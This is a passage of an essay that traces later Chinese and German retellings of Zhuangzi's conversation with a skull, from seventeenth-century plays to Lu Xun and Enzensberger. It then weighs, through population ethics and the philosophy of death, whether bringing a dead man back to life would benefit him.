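Other seventeenth-century versions make it less clear that the revival was a kindness. Ding Yaokang included one in a novel, where the revived man argues his case in song and accuses Master Zhuang of being a heretic monk who practises black magic. In a long ballad by Du Hui, which doubles the questions to thirty-six songs, Master Zhuang has planned the whole episode as a trick to convert the magistrate. He revives the dead man for the sake of the magistrate's salvation, and the man dies again once he has served that purpose.

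Wang Yinglin, who died in 1644, cut the dead man's part further in his play *Free and Easy Roamings*. When the magistrate asks about the skeleton's background, Master Zhuang replies curtly that other works have already dealt with its job and sex. Wang was more interested in the greed of the living. Master Zhuang's servant will do anything to get a coin from between the skull's clenched teeth, and lectures his master on how money rules the world. The magistrate needs a sensational case before his three-year term ends, or he won't be promoted. Both become Master Zhuang's disciples and question him so closely about his rejection of fame and profit that he has to admit that Buddhist emptiness is superior to the Daoist ideal of long life. No one had won an argument against him since the skull. Modern scholars have found this ending disappointing.

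### A peasant without clothes

Lu Xun (1881–1936), whom many consider the greatest modern Chinese writer, ended his last book of fiction, *Old Tales Retold*, with the short play "Resurrecting the Dead". Idema points out that Lu Xun must have known Ding Yaokang's version, because he discussed Ding's novel at length in his history of Chinese fiction. But Lu Xun makes Master Zhuang a fool, whereas he is always wise in the older plays and ballads.

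Master Zhuang is hurrying to see the king of Chu, who has invited him, when he finds a skull and decides to bring its owner back to life. Ghosts and the Master of Fate, who looks exactly like him, warn him against it. In Pohl's account in *Who is who*, Master Zhuang argues that the man should live again because he has a wife and children, overlooking that they would be long dead too. The argument made some sense in chapter 18, where he also proposed to have the family restored.

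Idema and Pohl disagree about who performs the revival. Idema says Master Zhuang does it by reciting a spell, which Lu Xun assembled from the opening lines of two primers that Chinese children used to memorize. Pohl says the Master of Fate does it, after remarking that Master Zhuang is good with words but bad with actions. Pohl is probably right. If the spell only summons the Master of Fate, both descriptions make sense, and so does a later scene in which Master Zhuang tries to undo the revival and fails because the god doesn't come back.

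The man who jumps up is a peasant with no clothes on, who was taking some presents to his in-laws when he died. He thinks he has been asleep, but Master Zhuang works out that he has been dead for about five hundred years and wants to hear all about the period he lived in. The peasant wants his clothes and his bundle, and assumes this stranger has stolen them. In Wang Yinglin's play, Master Zhuang had the skeleton covered with a gown before reviving it, but Lu Xun's Master Zhuang did not. He concedes that his own clothes have no intrinsic value, but says he can't spare any because he has to appear before a king.

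According to Idema, Master Zhuang gets the peasant's permission before trying to turn him back into a skeleton, though no one had asked the peasant's permission before bringing him to life. When the attempt fails, Master Zhuang blows a police whistle. The policeman who comes running is from Lu, the home state of Confucius. He lets Master Zhuang go because his superior admires Master Zhuang's philosophy. The peasant begs the policeman for help, gets none and attacks him. The play ends with the policeman desperately blowing his own whistle.

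Pohl reads the play as an attack on Daoists for their indifference to ordinary people, and thinks Lu Xun dropped the subject of life and death entirely. The play does attack Daoists, but Lu Xun was not a complete outsider to their thought. Made in China Journal's *Resurrecting the Dead* quotes his admission in 1926 that Zhuangzi had often "poisoned" his thinking. Nobody in the play debates whether death is better than life, but Lu Xun does raise a problem that the old story did not need to consider, because the skull refused to come back. A man who returns to life needs things, and whoever revived him may owe them to him.

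Lu Xun had once imagined people asleep in an airtight iron house, about to suffocate, and wondered whether anyone should wake them if they had no way out. Idema suggests reading the play as an answer to that puzzle, and more generally as a satire on intellectuals who rouse the masses with a simple message and then look after themselves. The peasant's misery comes from the way Master Zhuang treats him, and a pair of trousers would have relieved much of it, so it is weak evidence for the skull's claim that human life is nothing but toil.

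Sources also disagree by a year about the book's date. Pohl gives 1935, as does Tan in *Retelling Stories as a Way to Catharsis*, while Idema gives 1936. Made in China Journal gives January 1936, which supports Idema. Lu Xun finished the play in December 1935, which may explain the earlier date.

### The philosopher becomes the skull

The German writer Hans Magnus Enzensberger reworked Lu Xun's play for radio in 1978 as "The Dead Man and the Philosopher". He follows Lu Xun until Master Zhuang refuses to part with his clothes. Then the peasant steals Master Zhuang's horse and rides off. The policeman recommends equanimity, as Master Zhuang had to the peasant, and Master Zhuang tells him to go to hell with it. The policeman recites the butterfly dream and mentions that his philosophical superior has moved elsewhere, and that the new one thinks all philosophers should hang.

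Left alone in the dark, Master Zhuang accidentally calls up the Master of Fate and asks for his horse and his writings. The god tells him that books aren't the most important things in life. Master Zhuang says that he is sick of wisdom and wishes he were dead, and the god offers to grant the wish. Master Zhuang immediately tries to take it back, because he is afraid that worms will eat him. The god reassures him that he will be a clean white skull, already dead for five hundred years. Master Zhuang had earlier had a man brought to life without the man's consent, and he now dies after withdrawing his own.

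Pohl prefers Enzensberger's play to Lu Xun's. He thinks it stages the butterfly dream, in which nobody has a fixed self and one thing keeps turning into another, so that by the end we can't tell the philosopher from the dead man. The exchange of places is neat, but Master Zhuang's terror counts against this reading, because he is sure that he is the one about to die and the thought of changing into something else doesn't comfort him.

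In the last scene the peasant, still naked on the stolen horse, is delighted to find a bundle of clothes. A skull lies beside it. He knocks on the skull, which sounds hollow, and asks it the questions Master Zhuang once asked, adding one of his own, whether it died of stupidity. He decides he must be the stupid one, since a dead man can't speak.

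## Would a return to life benefit the dead?

The skull turns Master Zhuang down because it expects to be worse off alive. Whether it is right depends on how well off it is now, how well off the revived man would be, and whether anyone can compare the two.

Some philosophers use the skull story to write about death. Chai, who finds stillness in the skull, also argues that nobody should fear death and that dying doesn't end a person's contribution to the world. Peruzzi, in *Questioning the Skull*, compares the *Zhuangzi* with *Hamlet*, whose prince also talks to a skull, to explore what people share in their experience of death. Both consider death from the perspective of the living. Whether Master Zhuang's offer would have benefited the dead man is closer to a question in population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that deals with creating people. Philosophers in that field developed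 their theories for other cases, so this section applies those theories to the skull and does not report the philosophers' own readings of the story.

### A dead man who is still there

The Greek philosopher Epicurus (341–270 BCE) argued that death is nothing to us. He thought that everything good or bad for a person lies in what they can feel, and that death ends all feeling. He also argued that no one exists and is dead at the same time, so there is no time at which being dead could harm anyone.

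The skull still exists after death, since it remembers being alive and declines an offer to return to life. Its testimony is therefore about an afterlife and has no direct bearing on annihilation. If true, it would show that the dead can be happy if they continue to exist, which offers little comfort to someone who expects death to end their existence.

Suppose instead that the man by the road had been annihilated. If Epicurus is right, leaving him dead would not harm him, because nobody would be there to miss anything. But if he were revived, he could feel again and have good things. An Epicurean could call those good things a benefit while denying that their absence would have been a harm. Epicurus himself might still not have wanted to be revived, since he held that, for anyone who understands the limits of pleasure, endless time contains no more pleasure than a limited time.

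Nagel (1970) gives the best-known modern reply in *Death*. He sets the afterlife aside and asks whether it is bad to die if death is the permanent end of a person. He agrees with Epicurus that being dead is not unpleasant, but on his deprivation account, death is bad because of the good life it takes away. He also argues that people can suffer a misfortune without experiencing it. For example, a man whose friends betray him behind his back is unfortunate even if he never finds out.

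On this modern view, Liu writes, death usually deprives a person of valuable experiences and opportunities, cherished relationships, and whatever they have achieved or invested in a lifetime. Master Zhuang offers to restore a good part of this, since a body would make experiences possible and a family and neighbours would provide relationships. The offer would be sensible if death had annihilated the man, but then he could not have heard it.

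Nagel considers something close to restoration. He thinks that the good years of a life need not be continuous, and that people find long-term freezing attractive because the sleeper would experience it as a continuation of the same life. Three hundred years might feel like only an abrupt change of scene. If so, the value of a return depends on how much has vanished in the meantime, not on the length of time in the grave. Lu Xun's peasant found this when he woke five centuries after he was due to visit his in-laws.

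An old objection to this, made by the Roman poet Lucretius and repeated by the German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer, is that nobody minds not having existed before birth, so it is absurd to mind not existing after death. Nagel answers that the two periods differ. A person could have lived on past the moment he died, but he could not have been born much earlier, because anyone born then would have been a different person. Only the time after his death is therefore a loss to him. The same reasoning applies to years restored by a return to life, as long as the person who lives them is the person who died.

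### Ten, four and nothing

Whether a return to life would benefit the skull depends heavily on what death is like, as a numerical example shows. Suppose we can measure the skull's welfare for each year, and the revived man would live for thirty years before dying again. His life would be reasonably good, with a welfare of 4 a year.

| What death is like | Welfare per year in death | Welfare per year if restored | Effect over thirty years |
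|---|---|---|---|
| As the skull describes it | 10 | 4 | Loss of 180 |
| Annihilation, counted as zero | 0 | 4 | Gain of 120 |
| Annihilation, with no welfare level | None | 4 | No subtraction possible |

In the first case, restoration leaves the skull worse off by 6 a year, although the life on offer is a good one. The skull can therefore refuse life without thinking it bad. It may think life is bad anyway, since it mentions only toil. If the true value of human life were below zero, it would be better not to restore an annihilated man either. The axe, disgrace and hunger in Master Zhuang's guesses show how a life could become that bad.

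The first case is also odd because the skull says that its years have no end, so it can look forward to an infinite total whether or not it spends thirty years alive. We see the loss only when we compare being alive for those thirty years with being dead for them. Having endless years gives the skull a reason not to mind the loss much, but it would still need a reason to return.

The second and third cases differ only in whether an annihilated person has a welfare of zero or no welfare at all. The difference matters because 4 minus 0 is 4, but without a second welfare level there is no subtraction to do. The philosopher Melinda Roberts has argued that people who never exist have zero wellbeing, because they have no properties and an empty set of properties adds up to zero wellbeing. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *The Value of Existence*, reply that a person must exist to have wellbeing,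 and that Roberts contradicts herself by giving a level of wellbeing to someone who has no properties. Bykvist, in *The Benefits of Coming into Existence*, likewise holds that nothing has value for people who don't exist, "not even neutral value".

If they are right, the annihilated dead presumably have no welfare level either. But we can do the subtraction without one by comparing whole lives instead of years. Suppose the man's first life was worth 100 in total. If nobody revives him, his life comes to 100, and if Siming does, it comes to 220. The gain is still 120, and we can calculate it without assigning him a welfare level for the time he was dead. Defenders of the deprivation account usually make the same comparison when they say that an early death was bad for someone. These totals assume that a life's value is roughly the sum of the value of its years. Many philosophers doubt this,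 but a less simple way of valuing lives would still give two lives to compare.

This works because the man has already lived. Someone who never exists has no first life to put on the other side.

### Better than never having lived?

Comparativists claim that existing can be better for a person than never existing, but other philosophers disagree. John Broome makes the main objection. If it were better for a woman to live than never to have lived, then never having lived would have been worse for her. But if she had never lived, there would have been no "her" for it to be worse for. Broome concludes that living can't be better for her than never having lived.

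Parfit (1984) accepted the objection in an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, but argued that creating people can still benefit them. He began with the rule that we benefit people only if we make them better off than they would otherwise have been at the time. If we say that a living man is better off than he would be if he had died, we are treating having ceased to exist as a state in which someone can be worse off, and it is hard to see why never existing should be different. If we deny this, the rule implies that saving a man's life doesn't benefit him. We would then have to relax the rule for saving lives, and could relax it for giving life as well.

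A stricter opponent could say that an act benefits someone only if it is better for that person, and that dying can be worse for someone even though it doesn't leave them in a worse state. On this view, saving someone's life can benefit them, but giving them life can't. Parfit replied that being created can be good for someone without being better than the alternative. He added that if he benefited from having his life saved just after it began, he need not deny that he benefited from having it begun. The argument is persuasive within its limits, though Parfit claimed only that his view was defensible.

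Arrhenius and Rabinowicz think Broome was too cautious. In their analysis, the claim that existing is better for Ann than not existing describes a relation between Ann and two possible states of affairs. The states are abstract, and we can compare them even though only one is actual. Ann is a concrete person and has to exist for the relation to hold. Since she does exist, the claim can be true. If she had never existed, the relation would not have held, and nothing would have been better or worse for her. Broome's conclusion therefore doesn't follow. They suggest that it seems to follow because we are used to comparing outcomes in which the person exists both times.

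Arrhenius and Rabinowicz must still explain what "better for" means when Ann has a level of welfare in only one of the two outcomes. They propose imagining Ann's guardian angel, who cares about Ann alone. The angel would prefer a good life for her to no life, and no life to a wretched one. This is intuitive, but it may not persuade anyone who shares Broome's doubts. The angel has to prefer one outcome for Ann's sake, and Arrhenius and Rabinowicz admit that it is hard to define "for her sake" without already knowing what is better for her. They do show that comparativism avoids the absurdity Broome found in it, but it is harder to settle whether comparativism is true.

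Other comparativists go further. In *On the social and personal value of existence*, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2015) argue that never existing can be worse for a potential person who would have had a good life. Holtug (2001), in *On the value of coming into existence*, finds that not coming into existence can, in an important sense, harm someone.

Broome's objection doesn't apply to the dead man by the road. It depends on there never having been anyone, and this man had parents and grew old enough for Master Zhuang to guess that he had a wife. He has lived, whether or not Siming revives him. So someone who agrees with Broome about the unborn can still say that being revived would be better for him and that being left dead would be worse. An Epicurean will still object that he doesn't exist at the time of the offer. But anyone who thinks that murder harms its victim already accepts that we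 can compare a dead person's actual life with the longer one he might have had.

### Creating, prolonging and restoring

McMahan (2013), in *Causing People to Exist and Saving People's Lives*, names the two kinds of benefit involved. An existential benefit goes to someone who would not have existed without the act that confers it, while an ordinary benefit goes to someone who would have existed anyway. If we create a person who lives to eighty, the benefit is existential, and it is usually good for him without being better for him than never existing. If we save a person from dying at sixty and he lives to eighty, the benefit is ordinary, and withholding it would be worse for him.

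Restoration looks like an ordinary benefit on this scheme, because the man existed long before anyone thought of reviving him. Twenty restored years could benefit him as much as twenty years added before his death. But restoration resembles creation in that an annihilated man has to be brought back from nothing, whereas someone whose life we prolong exists throughout. It may be unclear what makes the new man the old one. New flesh on old bones might only produce a stranger who resembles him, and the benefit would then be existential and go to the stranger. Master Zhuang doesn't face this problem, because the skull he is talking to remembers its life and would be the one to receive the body.

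McMahan also distinguishes several meanings of "harm". An act can leave people worse off than they would otherwise have been, worse off than they were before, or in a condition that is bad in itself. Moving the skull from 10 to 4 would harm it in the first two senses but not in the third. Master Zhuang can therefore be right that a life with family and friends is good and still be offering the skull something harmful.

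The South African philosopher David Benatar, an antinatalist, gives more weight than most to the difference between starting a life and continuing one. Philosophy Now's *The Goodness of Existence* explains that he thinks procreation is wrong because of the suffering it inflicts on those who are born. But he sets different standards for starting and continuing a life, so he isn't committed to thinking that everyone would be better off dead. Similarly, a film can be bad enough that it wasn't worth going to see, but not bad enough to walk out of. In his view no life is worth starting, but many are worth continuing because people who already exist have an interest in going on.

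Restoration falls between starting a life and continuing one. Benatar's case against starting lives relies on the claim that missing pleasures are not bad unless someone is deprived of them. Unlike an unborn person, a man who died young arguably was deprived of them, so this argument doesn't rule out reviving him. But an annihilated man has no present interest in continuing to live, and leaving him dead doesn't cut his life short.

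Benatar also thinks that death can be bad, partly because it deprives people of good things and partly because it annihilates them. A revived man would have to die again. If annihilation is bad in addition to the loss of good years, he would suffer it twice, and a merely tolerable second life might not be worth that. The skull survived its first death and enjoys being dead, so it would have much less to fear from dying again.

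### What does a refusal prove?

Schopenhauer thought the dead would agree with the skull. He wrote in 1844 that if someone knocked on their graves and asked whether they wanted to rise again, they would shake their heads. He credited this opinion to Socrates, who says in Plato's *Apology* that even the king of Persia would find few days and nights better than a night of dreamless sleep. The skull also compared its happiness with a king's.

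Schopenhauer agreed with Epicurus that death ends consciousness, so his remark about the dead shaking their heads is really a judgement about life. He held that people cling to life out of a blind will to live, while knowledge shows them how little it is worth. He imagines the dead as judges who have kept the knowledge but lost the will. But it is not obvious that they would judge well. Much of what makes life worthwhile comes from wanting things, and someone who no longer wants anything may be as poor a judge of it as someone who wants to live no matter what.

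In David Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779), a character named Demea suggests putting a similar question to the living, by asking our acquaintances whether they would live the last ten or twenty years over again. He predicts they will say no, but that the next twenty will be better. Demea takes this as proof of human misery. It could equally reflect a taste for novelty, since one can be glad to have read a long book and not want to start it again at once. Master Zhuang's offer falls somewhere between repeating old years and living new ones, because the skull would live new years with its old body, family and neighbours.

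Another of Hume's characters, Philo, gives the skull's refusal more support. He says that people stay alive because death terrifies them, not because they find life rewarding. If that is true, a living person's wish to go on living is poor evidence that life is good. The skull has already died, so this fear can't distort its answer.

How much a preference proves also depends on what welfare is. Parfit divides theories of welfare into three kinds. If welfare is happiness, the skull's refusal is useful evidence, because the skull should know how it feels. If welfare is getting what one wants, the refusal comes closer to settling the matter, although the revived man might soon want to stay alive. If some things are good for people whether or not they want them, the skull could be mistaken about the value of a family. Parfit was drawn to a mixed view on which pleasure counts only when people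 take it in something worthwhile, such as knowledge or mutual love. The skull never mentions what it takes joy in, so on that view its 10 may be far too high.

Parfit borrows the example of Sigmund Freud, who refused painkillers near the end of his life because he preferred thinking in torment to being euphoric but confused. So a person can reasonably choose the less comfortable state. The skull chooses comfort, and nothing in its speech suggests that it considered the alternative for long.

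The best reason to trust the skull's opinion is still that it has experienced both life and death. In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill proposed that the better of two pleasures is the one preferred by almost everyone who knows both. But the skull is only one such judge. It may also have come to like death because, until Master Zhuang arrived, it had no prospect of leaving, and people often come to like what they can't change. Nagel describes an intelligent adult whom a brain injury reduces to the condition of a contented infant. Most people would call the injury a terrible misfortune for him, even though he is perfectly happy. His contentment can't show otherwise, because the injury has taken away his ability to care about what he lost. If death did something similar to the skull, its happiness is real but its opinion of life is less reliable.

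There are reasons to doubt that the skull has only talked itself into liking death. It argues well, remembers what rulers and work are like, and turns life down when it believes it could have it. We might expect people who had talked themselves into liking their situation to leave when given the chance. Benatar's view that people tend to discount their bad memories also supports the skull, since a skull with that habit would remember its life too fondly and still not want it back. But the same bias could apply to its present condition. The skull and the living Master Zhuang each prefer their own state, as we would expect if everyone grew attached to the state they were in.

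I think the skull's experience makes its own refusal reasonable, but isn't enough to show anyone else that death is better.

A better witness would be someone who had come back to life and still remembered being dead. Lu Xun's peasant came back to life, but he thought he had only been asleep.
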